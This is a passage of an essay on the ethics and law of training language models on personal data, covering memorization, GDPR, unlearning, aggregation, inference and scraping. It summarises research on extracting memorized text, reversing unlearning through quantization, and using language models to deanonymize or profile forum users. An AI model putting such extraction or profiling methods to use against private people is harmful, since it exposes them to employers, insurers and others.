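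A model differs most from the nurse in that it can be copied exactly. She can only retell the story to a colleague, and details drop out with each retelling. A model's weights are a computer file, so the ten-thousandth copy is as exact as the first. Some developers publish their weights on sites such as Hugging Face for anyone to download. After that, a developer cannot recall the copies or make the people who hold them apply its safeguards. Those people have never heard of the woman and owe her no discretion.

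The proofreader's memory has fidelity and persistence, and she seemed to do the woman no wrong by having it. Nobody else can read that memory or send a copy of it to the woman's employer. This suggests that access and copying matter most morally, and that fidelity and persistence matter chiefly because they determine what others will find if they have access. A model resembles a record in all four respects when it has memorized a passage that a user can extract, but it is closer to the nurse when it has kept only general patterns in how people write about rashes from thousands of pages.

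### Files, and what the clerk said aloud

Alito's argument about ownership would leave the woman with no say over a company's files, however much they held about her. European law gives her rights over information about herself whoever holds it, but only in certain forms. 5 Essex Chambers' *Endemol Shine* (2024), a bulletin by a group of London barristers, explains that the General Data Protection Regulation covers any automated processing of personal data. It covers other processing only if the data are part of a *filing system*, a structured set that people can search by specific criteria. The regulation doesn't cover what the nurse remembers, but it can apply to her if she starts a box of cards on patients, arranged by surname.

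Data protection laws cover card files but not memories, even though both may hold the same fact. One reason is that other people can search the cards, find one woman among thousands, and copy what they find. Legislators passed the first such laws in the 1970s in response to governments and companies putting files on computers, which made searching and copying far easier. A law about memory would also be impossible to enforce without inquiring into what people think.

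Endemol Shine Finland, a television production company, asked a Finnish district court to say orally whether a participant in its competition had been involved in criminal proceedings. Because the answer would be spoken, the request might have fallen outside the GDPR. In March 2024, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that telling the company would still be processing of personal data, because the information came from the court's register of persons, which was a filing system. The judges reasoned that letting people avoid the law by speaking instead of writing would defeat its purpose.

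The ruling extends the law to what somebody says from a file, but not to memory in general. A spectator who had sat through the man's trial could still describe it to the television company. The judges did not need to decide the harder case of a clerk who had read the register the week before and repeated the entry from memory. Their worry about loopholes suggests that the regulation would cover her, much as the Ohio court refused to excuse Robert Martin on the ground that he had memorized his client list.

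European data protection law covers automated processing of personal data however badly organised the data, with no need to show a filing system, so one common defence, that a language model isn't a database, fails. But the law applies to the model itself only if its weights contain personal data. If they do, a company needs a legal ground even to store or share the weights, and the woman can ask it to correct or erase what they hold about her. If they don't, her rights cover only the training and the chatbot's answers.

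### Whether weights contain personal data

In *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (July 2024), the data protection authority of the German city-state of Hamburg argued that a language model does not store personal data. A typical system breaks the name "Mia Müller" into the tokens "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller". Training makes the model more likely to follow "Mü" with "ller" than with "he", which would spell "Mühe", the German word for effort. The authority concluded that the weights hold such regularities of language and no information about Mia. It contrasted them with things that EU judges have treated as personal data, such as internet addresses, exam answers and vehicle identification numbers, each of which points to a particular person or to something that belongs to one. It also rejected a comparison with encryption, because no key can restore a model's training data the way a key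 completely restores an encrypted text. Denmark's authority had earlier likened a model to a statistical report, which is not personal data if it contains only totals and conclusions.

These steps describe how a model works and don't depend on how much anyone can extract from it. They would be equally true of a model that could recite half the web, which suggests that something is wrong with the inference. No letter of the alphabet refers to Mia Müller either, but a page that calls her a liar still contains information about her. Whether a page or a model contains such information depends on what can be recovered from all its parts together, and for a model only experiments can settle that.

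Nolte and colleagues make a similar reply. They argue that format doesn't matter in law, so a photograph stored as a string of numbers is personal data if someone can recognise the person in it. Even a half-wrong answer can identify someone. They also point out that nobody can type a name into a statistical report and get a description back. The Danish comparison seems to fit what a model learns from thousands of pages about lupus, but not a phone number it can recite.

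Nolte and colleagues edited a small open model to show that models store facts about people. The model originally completed the sentence "The last name of the president of the USA is" with "Trump". They changed its weights so that it answered "Macron" instead, while its answer to a question about the Eiffel Tower did not change. This is good evidence that a model's weights can store a fact about a person in a form that engineers can alter. It is weaker evidence about private people, because the president's name appears on an enormous number of pages. Nolte and colleagues chose him to avoid exposing anyone obscure, and maintain that their argument applies to any personal data.

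The Hamburg authority's further argument does depend on the facts of extraction. Under EU case law, information counts as personal only if someone could identify the person by lawful means and without disproportionate effort. The authority doubted that extraction met this standard. It argued that matches might be coincidences, that attacks take expertise and may break German law, and that attackers have to compare the output with the training data, which developers rarely publish. It dismissed a well-known estimate that one attack had cost only $200, because the figure covered the 25 million queries but not the experts' time or the work of checking the output against nine terabytes of text.

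Part of this argument is less convincing now. The authority wrote as though models recited training data mainly after further training for special tasks, but GPT-2 had recited strangers' contact details without any, and researchers have since extracted most of a novel from a commercial chatbot. They can largely rule out coincidence by comparing the results with those for text the model was not trained on. An attacker who wants the woman's phone number can also use it without proving that it came from the training data. The authority's point about effort is stronger. If a private person appears on only one page, extraction usually fails unless the attacker already has the text around the secret, and the legal test is what people are reasonably likely to do.

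In December 2024, at Ireland's request, the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the national authorities, gave its own answer in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects*. Under the opinion, a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could extract data about the people it was trained on directly from the model, even by probabilistic methods, or that a user could obtain such data through queries, deliberately or by accident. Regulators must judge each model separately and consider all the means that the company or anyone else would be reasonably likely to use.

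Nolte and colleagues read this as implying that most such models are personal data. The Board itself only refused to presume that they are all anonymous, and it listed measures that could help a company show that its model is. The Board's test, unlike the tokens argument, depends on how easily personal data can be extracted. The Board and Hamburg should agree about memorized passages that would take longer than the age of the universe to extract, because the likelihood of obtaining them is insignificant. They disagree about text that a determined person could get. Germany's federal commissioner, BfDI (2025), has also stated that language models can reproduce personal information word for word. This conflicts with the Hamburg view less than it seems to, because Hamburg accepts that a chatbot's answers can contain personal data and denies only that the model stores any.

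*Language models with and without personal data*, an article by the Swiss law firm VISCHER, takes an intermediate position. It argues that a model contains the few personal details it memorized because they occurred often in training, and that the right prompt can retrieve them. A company using the model then has to ask how likely anyone is to enter such a prompt in its particular setting. This view fits the evidence better than either extreme, although models also memorize some details that appeared only once or twice in training.

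*LLMs Are Not Databases*, a brief by the American law-and-economics centre ICLE, defends something close to Hamburg's conclusion for the United States. It argues that American privacy law mostly punishes disclosure or misuse, so a company should be responsible for what its chatbot outputs and not for the model's weights. It considers the risk small partly because it takes the GPT-2 experiment to show a success rate of 0.1%, but that figure is only a minimum. Privacy International, a campaign group, starts from the opposite premise in *Large language models and data protection*, that a model's weights do contain information about people, and says this is why companies struggle to find, correct or delete it.

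The dispute also affects who is responsible when a developer has trained a model unlawfully. On the Hamburg view, the unlawful training does not make another company's later use of the model unlawful. The Board holds that a company taking over a model that still contains personal data should check whether the developer obtained the data lawfully. The unlawful training stops mattering to later use only if the model has been made truly anonymous. People generally judged the doctors who had practised on anaesthetised women in much the same way.

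The legal label matters less morally than it does to the companies. The woman mainly cares whether someone can get her story out of the model, which is close to what the Board's test checks. But the label would still determine whether she could make a company do anything about it.

### The case for forgetting

The legal scholar Viktor Mayer-Schönberger made the best-known case for forgetting in *Delete* (2009). He argued that for most of history people forgot by default, and remembering took effort and money, until cheap storage and easy searching reversed this. One of his examples is Andrew Feldmar, a Canadian psychotherapist. In 2006, a US border guard searched for Feldmar online and found a journal article in which he mentioned taking LSD in the 1960s, and American officials barred him from the country.

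Mayer-Schönberger thought that such memory is harmful. It gives whoever holds the information power over the person it describes, and that person may become as guarded as Brennan feared. It also distorts judgement about time, because a fact from forty years ago appears beside one from last week. People change, and forgetting lets others treat them as they are now without having to decide to forgive them. He proposed that people set an expiry date whenever they save a file, so that remembering would again take a deliberate choice.

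The reply is that forgetting also helps people avoid answering for what they did, and that it destroys evidence. The value of forgetting depends on what is forgotten and who needs to know it. Voters may need to know about a minister's old fraud for decades, while only the woman's readers ever had any reason to know about her illness. Feldmar's article could have sat on library shelves for a century without troubling him. It became dangerous when a guard could find it in seconds by typing his name, so persistence alone did not cause the harm.

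A model does some of the forgetting that Mayer-Schönberger wanted. It is trained on far more text than it can store, and most individual pages leave no recoverable trace. But what it keeps does not depend on whether anyone still needs the information, and it has no expiry date.

### Who can forget on request

People cannot forget on request, so we ask them only to keep quiet. Developers can choose what goes into the training data and can train again without a particular person's data, so one might conclude that they owe more.

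Being able to erase something removes an excuse for keeping it, but isn't in itself a reason to erase it. The proofreader who never bothered to erase the woman's post seemed blameless because the post was safe with her. If she could not help reciting it, she ought to erase it, and would have little excuse for not doing so if she had the means. By the same reasoning, developers owe the woman the removal of her post if others might extract it, and the easier it would have been to remove, the stronger that obligation is. If nobody can extract the post, the woman's claim to have it removed is much weaker, however easy or hard removal would be.

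Personal data is easiest to remove before training. Lokke Moerel, a law professor, writes in an article for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that European regulators expect developers to exclude some sources, such as health forums, from their training data. Moerel notes that deleting every mention of people would go too far, because a model needs sentences about people to learn how such sentences work.

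The options for removing personal data are worse after training. *Unlearning* methods try to remove the data's influence from a finished model, ideally so that it matches a model trained without that data. Retraining from scratch achieves this, but takes months for a large model, according to Moerel. In 2021, Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues proposed dividing the data into portions, training a separate model on each and combining their answers, so that a deletion requires retraining only one of them. Nolte and colleagues point out that companies can't add this to an existing system.

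Most methods for language models adjust the finished weights instead. A simple one runs training backwards on the unwanted text, changing each weight *w* to *w* + η·∂*L*/∂*w* to raise the loss *L*, while ordinary training on other text keeps the model useful. The model then becomes much less likely to recite the woman's post, but the information often remains in the weights. Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues tested several such methods in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*. The models kept on average 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to forget. When the researchers stored the weights with less precision, a routine way to make models cheaper to run, the figure rose to 83%. Unlearning had changed the weights so little that rounding them largely undid it.

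Editing a single fact is no more reliable. When Nolte and colleagues asked their altered model about the president in different words, it answered "Trump" again. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), Bruce Lee and colleagues describe a more thorough method. They trained a fresh model to imitate one that had been through unlearning, and the new model mostly did not learn the suppressed information. In their tests, it resisted attempts to recover that information about as well as a model trained on clean data, and took 60% to 80% as much computing. No company will use that much computing to remove one woman's post, although it might handle a year's requests together when it builds its next model. ICLE still calls unlearning "technically immature".

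Moerel therefore prefers to block the output. A filter can stop a chatbot from answering questions about private people without changing the weights. We ask the same of the nurse, who may remember as long as she doesn't tell, and it would satisfy the woman if it worked. But filters are crude. In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT broke off whenever it was about to write certain names, including Brian Hood, the name of an Australian mayor it had earlier falsely described as a convicted criminal. As a result, it couldn't name anyone else called Brian Hood either. Users sometimes find ways around a filter, and people who have downloaded the weights can run them without one.

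Moerel also thinks that offering people rights over training data misleads them, because deleting a page does nothing to models already trained and may not change the next one. That is true of facts that appear on many pages. But if a post exists in only one place, deleting it before the next training run prevents the new model from reciting it. The woman's request would then have an effect, though perhaps not for several months, and not on copies of the old model that people have already downloaded.

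Developers sometimes argue that they can no longer find or remove what a model holds about one person. A clinic that shuffled its patients' files into unlabelled boxes could say the same, but it would still be expected to hand over or destroy a file, because it chose to shuffle them. Training is useful and shuffling files is not, but developers chose to train while they still had the original text and could have left forum posts out.

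## Scale, aggregation and inference

A developer who left the woman's post out of the training data would still train on what many millions of other people wrote. The most common reply to the argument from human learning starts from this difference in numbers. The nurse has read a few hundred posts and talks to a few dozen patients a week, while a chatbot's model has trained on much of the public web and answers millions of people. Critics usually call the difference "scale", a word that covers separate claims about three things: *breadth*, the number of people a learner learns about; *joining*, the number of facts it puts together about each of them; and *reach*, the number of people who can use the result.

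Collecting facts about many people, joining many facts about one person, and spreading facts to many readers can each occur without the others, so an argument about one proves little about the rest. A census covers many households but joins only a few facts about each. A private detective may join hundreds of facts about one man and report them to one client. A newspaper may print a single fact about one woman for many readers.

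### When harmless acts add up

Defenders of training can answer all three claims with one argument. If the nurse wrongs nobody by reading one post, she wrongs nobody by reading each one after it, up to the millionth. A developer does the same thing far more often, so on this argument it wrongs nobody either.

This works only if the effects of each act are independent of the other acts. A man who sees a woman leave her house at eight has learned nothing useful. If he writes down when she leaves every day for a year, he knows when the house will be empty, which no single entry shows. *The Great Scrape* (Solove and Hartzog, 2025) cites a court's view that "overzealous" watching can violate someone's privacy even in public. The plaintiff, Ralph Nader, was a critic of General Motors' cars who said that the company's agents had followed him into a bank and stood close enough to see which banknotes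 he withdrew.

The philosopher Derek Parfit described a harder case in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), in which each of a thousand torturers presses a button that increases the pain of a thousand victims by an amount too small to notice. The victims end up in agony, yet none of them would have felt a difference if any one torturer had not taken part. Parfit thought that each torturer still acts wrongly because of what they do together, and philosophers have since argued about how to divide the blame. A company that trains a model doesn't raise this puzzle, because it performs all the acts itself as one project, which we can judge as a whole.

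But the man's notes all concern the same woman, and the torturers all hurt the same victims. Someone who notes when a million different women leave home, once each, doesn't learn any woman's routine. Including more people does not by itself make the treatment of any one of them worse, but it makes it almost certain that someone will be harmed. Suppose each person whose posts go into a model has a one-in-a-million risk of serious harm from it. If ten million people are in the data, we should expect about ten victims, and the chance that there are none is *e*⁻¹⁰, or about 1 in 22,000.

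Each person's risk is still only one in a million, as it would be if the company had trained on her posts alone. But training on more people's posts makes it reasonable for the company to spend more on reducing that risk. Spending a million dollars on a filter that halved the risk would be absurd if it protected one person, but for ten million people it would prevent about five serious injuries at $200,000 each. A company that refused to pay for it would need a strong justification.

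### Practical obscurity

In *US Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee* (1989), the US Supreme Court considered facts that were individually public. Journalists had asked the FBI for the criminal record of Charles Medico, whose family's company had allegedly won defence contracts through a corrupt congressman. The FBI had compiled such records on more than 24 million people from police reports from around the country. The journalists argued that Medico had no privacy interest in arrests and convictions already in public records.

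The justices disagreed in a passage that Solove and Hartzog quote. They saw a "vast difference" between records scattered across courthouses and police stations and "a computerized summary located in a single clearinghouse of information". They called the protection that scattered records give *practical obscurity*. The Court reasoned similarly decades later about Timothy Carpenter's phone logs.

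The ruling let the FBI keep its summaries and only excused it from handing them out, so the justices objected to releasing the compiled facts to the public, not to compiling them. It also took away one way for reporters to check on a defence contractor. Practical obscurity discourages people from gathering information by making it laborious. Anyone could have pieced together Medico's record by visiting enough courthouses, but hardly anyone would have done so without a strong reason.

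Combining facts can also identify someone whom no single fact identifies. About twelve thousand Americans share any given birth date, and thousands usually share a postcode. But roughly 30,000 postcodes, 29,000 birth dates in an 80-year span and two sexes make about 1.7 billion combinations. That is several times the number of Americans, so most people have a combination that no one else shares. The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney estimated that these three facts uniquely identify 87% of the US population.

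Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested how well obscurity still protects people who post under pseudonyms. They took 338 users of Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn pages. A model summarised what each had written, and the researchers had names, links and other direct identifiers removed. An AI agent that could search the web then used the summaries to name 226 users correctly (67%) and 25 wrongly, at a cost of $1 to $4 a person. In a larger matching test, with the system set so that 99% of its matches were right, it found 45.1% of the true matches, compared with 0.1% for an older technique.

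People who link a forum account to their professional profile are not trying to hide, and Lermen and colleagues accept that most pseudonymous users would be harder to find. They also tried to identify the scientists in 33 partly redacted interviews and identified nine, though they had to judge the matches by hand. Their conclusion that practical obscurity "no longer holds" is well supported for people who have left many distinctive details over the years, but it goes somewhat beyond this evidence for careful users. They add that a skilled investigator could do everything the models do, but at a much higher cost. The woman's obscurity protected her from a curious colleague with only an evening and two dollars to spend, though never from an enemy who could afford an investigator.

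### Inferring what nobody disclosed

The agent found those people by reading and searching on request, and did not need to have memorized anything about them. *Inference* differs from recall because it means deriving an undisclosed fact about a person from disclosed ones.

For *Beyond Memorization* (2023), the first large experiment on the subject, Staab, Vero and colleagues collected 5,814 comments from 520 Reddit profiles. They spent about 112 hours in total trying to work out each user's age, sex, education, occupation, relationship status, income, location and place of birth, then asked nine language models to do the same. To illustrate the method without exposing a real user, they made up a comment about getting stuck at a junction waiting for a "hook turn". GPT-4 inferred that the writer came from Melbourne, where drivers make some right turns from the left-hand lane.

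GPT-4's first guess matched the researchers' answer 85.5% of the time, and one of its first three guesses matched 95.2% of the time. It got 86.2% of locations and 62.5% of incomes right, though there were only 40 incomes to guess. The researchers estimated that it was about 100 times cheaper and 240 times faster than human readers. Its accuracy on locations was still about 55% after commercial software removed every place name, age and organisation it could detect. The model had memorized almost none of the comments, so it was not simply repeating text it had seen.

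The researchers' answers covered only traits they could work out themselves, so the test measured how well models agree with human readers, who may have been wrong. *GraphProfiler* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026) used a better check. It reran the method with a later model, GPT-4o, on 208 real Reddit histories whose users had publicly labelled their own age or sex, after removing comments that stated either directly. The method was right 92.1% of the time on these histories and 88.7% of the time on 269 invented profiles with eight traits.

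Khan and colleagues also built a system that traces each guess to particular posts, typically about 3% of a person's history. Given only those posts, a model guessed correctly 51.9% of the time, compared with 7.5% when given the same number of randomly chosen posts. A few remarks among hundreds can therefore reveal a trait. A human reader could make the same guess from those remarks but would have to find them first.

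Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents*, combined far more facts about each person. Their agents read the histories of 250 Reddit users, about 857 posts and comments each, and drew an average of 86 personal details about each user, including health conditions and relationships. Two of the researchers checked a sample and agreed with nearly all of it, but they judged only whether the posts supported each detail, and nobody asked the users whether the details were true.

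Inference also has limits. *Evaluating LLM Alignment on Personality Inference from Real-World Interview Data* (2025) reports that no model's estimates of people's personality traits correlated above 0.26 with the measured traits, so they explained at most about 7% of the variation between people. The models were small by current standards, but the result suggests that someone's hometown is much easier to infer from their words than their temperament.

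People are poor at foreseeing what others can infer from what they write, so leaving out a fact, such as an illness, does not necessarily keep it private. In *Beyond PII*, Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025) showed 240 Americans short texts and asked which traits a model could infer from each. Participants did only a little better than chance. When told the trait and asked to rewrite the text to hide it, they succeeded 28% of the time. Most tried paraphrasing, which worked worst, while making the text vaguer worked better.

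An AI assistant can also reveal private facts without stating them. *InferPriv* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested assistants that remember private facts about an invented user and answer routine messages for them. An assistant that knows a traveller has diabetes might never mention it but ask the hotel for a low-sugar breakfast and a refrigerator for medical supplies. A separate model read each reply and guessed the user's condition, religion or financial situation. When told to protect privacy, GPT-6.1 Sol, Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash almost never stated the private fact. Yet in 16% to 25% of cases, at least one of five replies gave it away, even after subtracting the correct guesses the separate model made when the assistant knew nothing private. Similarly, a nurse who stops naming patients when she gossips may still give one away by what she asks the pharmacist.

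Mireshghallah and Li think researchers have neglected inference and aggregation. For *Position: Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!* (2025), they used a model to sort 1,322 papers on AI and privacy from leading conferences between 2016 and 2025. Of these, 48.4% concerned leaks of training data and 43.6% concerned the exposure of users' conversations. Only 5.8% concerned inference, and 0.2% concerned what they call aggregation, in which a model finds scattered facts and combines them. In one of their examples, ChatGPT read a comment hidden in a web page's code and found the name of somebody's cat, a detail that websites often ask for before they reset a password.

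A count of papers can't show which danger is greater, and some of the imbalance may exist because extraction is easier to measure. Mireshghallah and Li also call the risk of a model reciting its original training data overrated, which is hard to reconcile with the contact details that GPT-2 memorized from single pages. But they are right that solving memorization would do almost nothing to prevent inference. The employer could still use a model that can't recite any of its training data to learn what her posts imply.

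None of these experiments shows that training itself joins scattered facts about a private person. Friedl and Nicholas (2024) report in *Regulating Large Language Models* that 27 scholars and campaigners disagreed in July 2023 about whether models could derive "emergent" private information from dispersed data. Later experiments show that models can do this when somebody gives them the posts or lets them search the web. It is unclear whether the weights already combine such facts before anyone asks, and the models that Luo and colleagues tested could hardly connect a private person's name to an email address.

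### Predictions from other people's data

Models can make these inferences because they trained on what many other people wrote. To guess from a woman's remarks about tiredness and avoiding the sun that she has lupus, a model needs examples of people who have it, but she need not be one of them. Mühlhoff (2025), in *The Ethics of AI*, calls what is at stake *predictive privacy*. On this view, predicting sensitive things about people can wrong them even when the prediction rests on other people's data.

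Suppose that ten thousand people with lupus let a company study their posts, and it trains a model that uses people's shopping to estimate whether they have the disease. An insurer then applies the model to a woman who has never mentioned her health. Everyone in the training data consented, and she isn't in it, so refusing to take part wouldn't have protected her. Mühlhoff therefore treats responsibility as collective. He argues that the data that better-off users unintentionally generate helps companies control and discriminate against other people around the world.

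One reply is that people infer things about strangers all the time. A dermatologist on a bus may recognise a stranger's rash as lupus because of what she learned from hundreds of patients who never met him. Few people would think that she wrongs him by recognising it, or that her patients are complicit. Her knowledge isn't wrongful even if he didn't foresee that anyone could tell.

This reply seems right about the inference itself, but not about what people do with it. The dermatologist would be wrong to tell the stranger's employer. A landlord who gets rid of a tenant because she is pregnant behaves just as badly whether he guessed it or overheard it. If the insurer wrongs the woman, it does so by charging her more or turning her away because of what it predicted.

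A prediction can also be wrong, and a widely used model's errors affect more people. Suppose the insurer's model detects 90% of people with lupus and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else, and one customer in a thousand has the disease. Among 100,000 customers, it will flag 90 of the 100 who have lupus and 4,995 of the 99,900 who do not. About 98% of the people it flags do not have lupus. The dermatologist misjudges a passenger only now and then, and she can look again. If every insurer bought the same model, they would all wrongly flag the same people. Participants in the discussion that Friedl and Nicholas report worried that several employers might similarly reject the same job applicants because their software shares one underlying model.

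Predictive privacy is therefore more convincing as a limit on using predictions to make decisions about people than as a limit on learning general patterns. The insurer and a medical charity could use the same model, but only the insurer would be using it against the woman.

### The case against mass scraping

Solove and Hartzog object to an earlier step, the automated copying of web pages known as *scraping*. They argue that scraping personal data conflicts with nearly all the principles behind privacy law. Scrapers collect people's data without telling them, asking for consent or specifying a purpose. They take more than they need and keep it indefinitely, so deleting a page doesn't remove the copies. They also undermine the original website's promises about security and sharing.

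Scrapers usually defend the practice by saying that the pages are public. Solove and Hartzog reply that people rely on others overlooking them. Someone will take out the rubbish in pyjamas because few people are likely to pass by, without meaning to invite a permanent audience. Before posting anything, people would now have to imagine every use anyone might make of it, which nobody can do.

The nurse breaks many of the same rules. She doesn't notify the woman, specify a purpose, or delete what she remembers after a fixed period. Breaking these rules can't by itself make scraping wrong, so Solove and Hartzog need a reason why the rules should bind a company but not her, and the reason they give is scale. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, has argued that scraping is only automated browsing, which records what a human visitor could have recorded by hand. Solove and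 Hartzog answer that Clearview AI scraped more than three billion photographs for a face-recognition system it could never have built by hand. In their view, a large enough difference in risk amounts to a difference in kind.

This is a good answer about Clearview, which joins photographs of the same face and lets the police search them. It is weaker against developers of language models, because search engines also copy much of the web and let anyone search it by name. That threatens the woman more directly than model weights, which have no index. Solove and Hartzog don't want to abolish search engines. They think that banning scraping would cripple the internet, hamper journalists and researchers, and favour big companies that already hold plenty of data. They would permit scraping of personal data when it serves the public interest and the scraper accepts safeguards. If search engines pass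 that test, developers cannot be condemned for the breadth of their copying. Both should be judged by what they do with the copies and whether the public gains enough from it.

Pasquale, Malone and Ting (2025) also appeal to scale in *Copyright, Learnright, and Fair Use*. They propose giving copyright holders a right to license AI training because AI systems process information much faster and more cheaply than people. Speed matters in their argument because cheap substitutes may take authors' income. It would matter to the woman because it lets others find out about her with little effort.

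### A thousand clerks and a single user

Suppose a company hires a thousand clerks with ordinary memories to read the public web without taking notes. At 250 words a minute, eight hours a day, they would together read 120 million words a day. Mühlhoff puts the training data for GPT-3, a 2020 OpenAI model, at 500 billion words, which would take the clerks nearly 17 working years. They would learn a great deal about how people live, as experienced nurses do. Despite the project's enormous breadth, it is hard to name anyone it wrongs.

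Now suppose the company tells the clerks to write down what they read about each named person and combine their notes into one file per person. Most people would object, even with no computer involved. East Germany's secret police kept such files on paper. People would object before anyone had opened a file, because those who assemble files on named people expect someone to use them. We blamed the proofreader for a similar reason when we considered the case of the woman's post, kept in case the two ever competed for a flat.

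If the clerks keep no files but answer questions from the public, the effect of answering more people depends on what the clerks remember. Most can give only general advice, and the more people who hear it the better. But if one clerk remembers the woman's name and illness, each extra visitor makes it more likely that somebody will ask a question that leads the clerk to reveal them.

The effect of the number of users is easiest to see in a model trained on everything but used by only one person. If that person is a botanist who asks only about ferns, the millions of people in the training data have lost nothing they could reasonably mind losing. But if he employs a woman who posts anonymously, he could give the model a batch of anonymous posts and ask which of his staff wrote them, so one user is enough to harm her. Having many users matters to her mainly because it makes it more likely that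 one of them has power over her.

The moral objection from scale therefore rests mostly on joining facts about a person, and reach determines how often the joined facts get to someone who will use them against her. Breadth by itself mostly raises how much care a developer should take, and leaves the permission to learn general skills from a great many people largely intact. However, most of the joining in these experiments happened after training, when someone gave a model a person's posts and asked for a profile. Training gave the model this ability, much as a school teaches investigators their trade, but a company that also rents out the model to anyone who asks has to consider what its customers want it for.

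In 2023, Staab and colleagues found that models seldom refused requests to infer personal details from people's online comments. Google's models refused most often, 10.7% of the time, apparently in many cases because a comment touched on a subject such as domestic violence. Meta's never refused. The comparison with human learning can't excuse a company that lets anyone use its product to profile private people. A nurse would be wrong to compile a dossier on a woman and sell it to her employer, even if everything in it was public.

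## Who or what is learning

Suppose a company trained a model on exactly the pages the nurse has read, the model kept exactly what she has kept, and the company let it talk only to the people she talks to. The two would no longer differ in exactness, joining or reach, but the nurse would still be a person and the model a product. A person has rights that may entitle her to learn, and others can blame her for how she uses what she learned. Some philosophers think facts like these justify restricting AI training but not human learning.

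### Freedom of thought

In *The Right to Restrict AI Training* (2026), the philosopher James McIntyre looks for a right that would let a painter keep her work out of a training set without letting her stop art students from learning from it. Bozenhard sets out his reasoning in *Inspirational Responsibility, Intellectual Property, and AI Training* (2026). McIntyre supposes that the painter has a claim as broad as a patent holder's, which covers even uses of an invention that involve no copying. When a student studies her painting, this claim conflicts with the student's freedom of thought, which usually outweighs it. On his view, a model has no *moral status*, meaning that it does not matter morally for its own sake, so it has no freedom of thought to outweigh the painter's claim, and the company training it needs her permission.

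Few rights have stronger protection than freedom of thought, which the European Convention on Human Rights gives to everyone. *Closed-Loop Brain Devices in Offender Rehabilitation* distinguishes the right's inner side, having thoughts and beliefs, from its outer side, acting on a belief, for example by worshipping. Governments may sometimes restrict the outer side but never the inner side. McCarthy-Jones (2019), in *The Autonomous Mind*, divides the inner side into rights not to reveal one's thoughts, not to suffer penalties for them, and not to have others manipulate them. Other freedoms also depend on freedom of thought. *On Neurorights* quotes the US Supreme Court justice Benjamin Cardozo, who in 1937 called it "the matrix, the indispensable condition, of nearly every other form of freedom". For example, a student who could not freely learn from paintings could hardly paint or criticise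 freely.

The two sides of the right closely match the limits on what people may do with what they learn about others. The nurse may remember whatever she has read, but her profession restricts what she may repeat.

McIntyre comes to doubt that painters have so wide a claim, because of the nature of authorship. The philosopher Shoemaker, whom Bozenhard cites, had already given reasons for such a doubt in *Is AI Art Theft?* (2024). Nearly all artists absorb motifs and styles from earlier work. Patents restrict other people heavily, and American law makes them hard to get. Only 55.8% of applications filed between 1996 and 2005 succeeded. But anyone who creates something original gets a copyright automatically. If copyrights were as restrictive as patents, artists would owe fees for almost everything that had inspired them, and Shoemaker expects that struggling artists would pay the dominant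 sellers far more than they received. Freedom of thought would not exempt them, because it protects looking at a painting and learning from it, but not the outward act of selling a new one in the same style.

### Cameras in the gallery

McIntyre prefers a second argument, which doesn't depend on the wide claim. A gallery can forbid photography while letting visitors look at the paintings and remember them. Similarly, a website owner can let people browse the site but block programs that copy its pages for AI training.

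Bozenhard objects that this right belongs to the site's owner, who often isn't the creator. McIntyre accepts this but thinks creators can bargain with owners for protection. Bozenhard replies that only a few famous artists have that power. Most depend on galleries for buyers and a reputation, and on the big platforms for an audience. Owners can also change their rules or train models themselves. Meta trains on public Facebook and Instagram posts going back to 2007, and in many countries users have no practical way to refuse.

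The woman on the support forum is in a weaker position than the artists, since her leaving would hardly affect the forum. If her sister had written the post about her, she would have no dealings with the forum. A ban on photography lets the gallery decide who may copy a portrait, but the person in the portrait has no say.

The gallery's rule also concerns records that others can copy and pass on, rather than learners. The gallery would have the same reason to object to a visitor who drew perfect copies in a sketchbook, and no reason to turn away a robot guide that kept no images. The rule gives an owner a reason to treat a copying program differently from a person, but that reason would remain even if a person with full rights were using the program.

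### Answering for what one learns

McIntyre defines learning as extracting patterns from information, and he doubts that any difference in how machines do this matters morally. Bozenhard accepts the definition but argues that people, unlike models, learn with intentions and desires, are conscious of much of what they learn, and can answer for it. He proposes the term *inspirational responsibility* for what creators owe one another when they draw on others' work. This responsibility is partly moral, which includes giving credit, and partly aesthetic, which includes adding something of one's own. People blame plagiarists, and they praise James Joyce for what he made of Homer's *Odyssey* in *Ulysses*. Even someone who only reads a book of misogynistic jokes may have to explain why, but nobody would ask a model to justify extracting patterns from it. Bozenhard thinks that creative life would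 suffer badly without this responsibility, and that its absence in models gives a basis for restricting their training. He leaves open what right creators should have as a result.

*AI as artist* (2025) makes a similar distinction about credit, arguing that current generative AI cannot be the moral author of a work because it lacks intentions guided by reasoning about values.

Bozenhard raises the objection that the developers could answer for the book of jokes because they chose to include it. He replies, citing the philosopher Maximilian Kiener, that responsibility might then be spread so widely that there is too much of it. But Kiener's *AI and Responsibility* gives little support for the idea that nobody answers for training. Kiener describes a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver deserves no blame, but he owes the parents an account of what happened,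 and it would be appalling for him to tell them that the accident had nothing to do with him. Kiener concludes that a person must answer for a harm if she caused it or contributed to it and had an obligation to guard against it.

By this standard, many people must answer when an AI system does harm, including engineers, testers, executives and users. One person's duty to answer does not disappear because others share it. Kiener sees a practical difficulty, because victims cannot question everyone and singling out a few would be arbitrary. Someone suitably placed could solve this by openly accepting responsibility, so that holding them to account is no longer unfair. If a chatbot reproduces the woman's post, the people who should answer might include the engineer who put the forum in the training data, the manager who skipped the test for memorization and the employer who typed the prompts.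 The company could agree in advance to answer for its staff, as a hospital usually does for its nurses.

Suppose a clinic keeps a parrot in its waiting room, and the parrot repeats to visitors what it has heard patients say on the phone. The parrot has moral status because it can suffer, but it can't be held responsible for what it learns. That doesn't make its learning wrong. Nobody would mind if it had learned only to say "next, please", but if it repeats a diagnosis, the clinic should move it. Because the parrot can't be responsible, all the care has to come from the people who chose where to put it. Bozenhard is right that persons are responsible for what they learn and models are not, but this gives developers more responsibility and doesn't by itself show that they must not train models on personal data.

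### Blaming a machine

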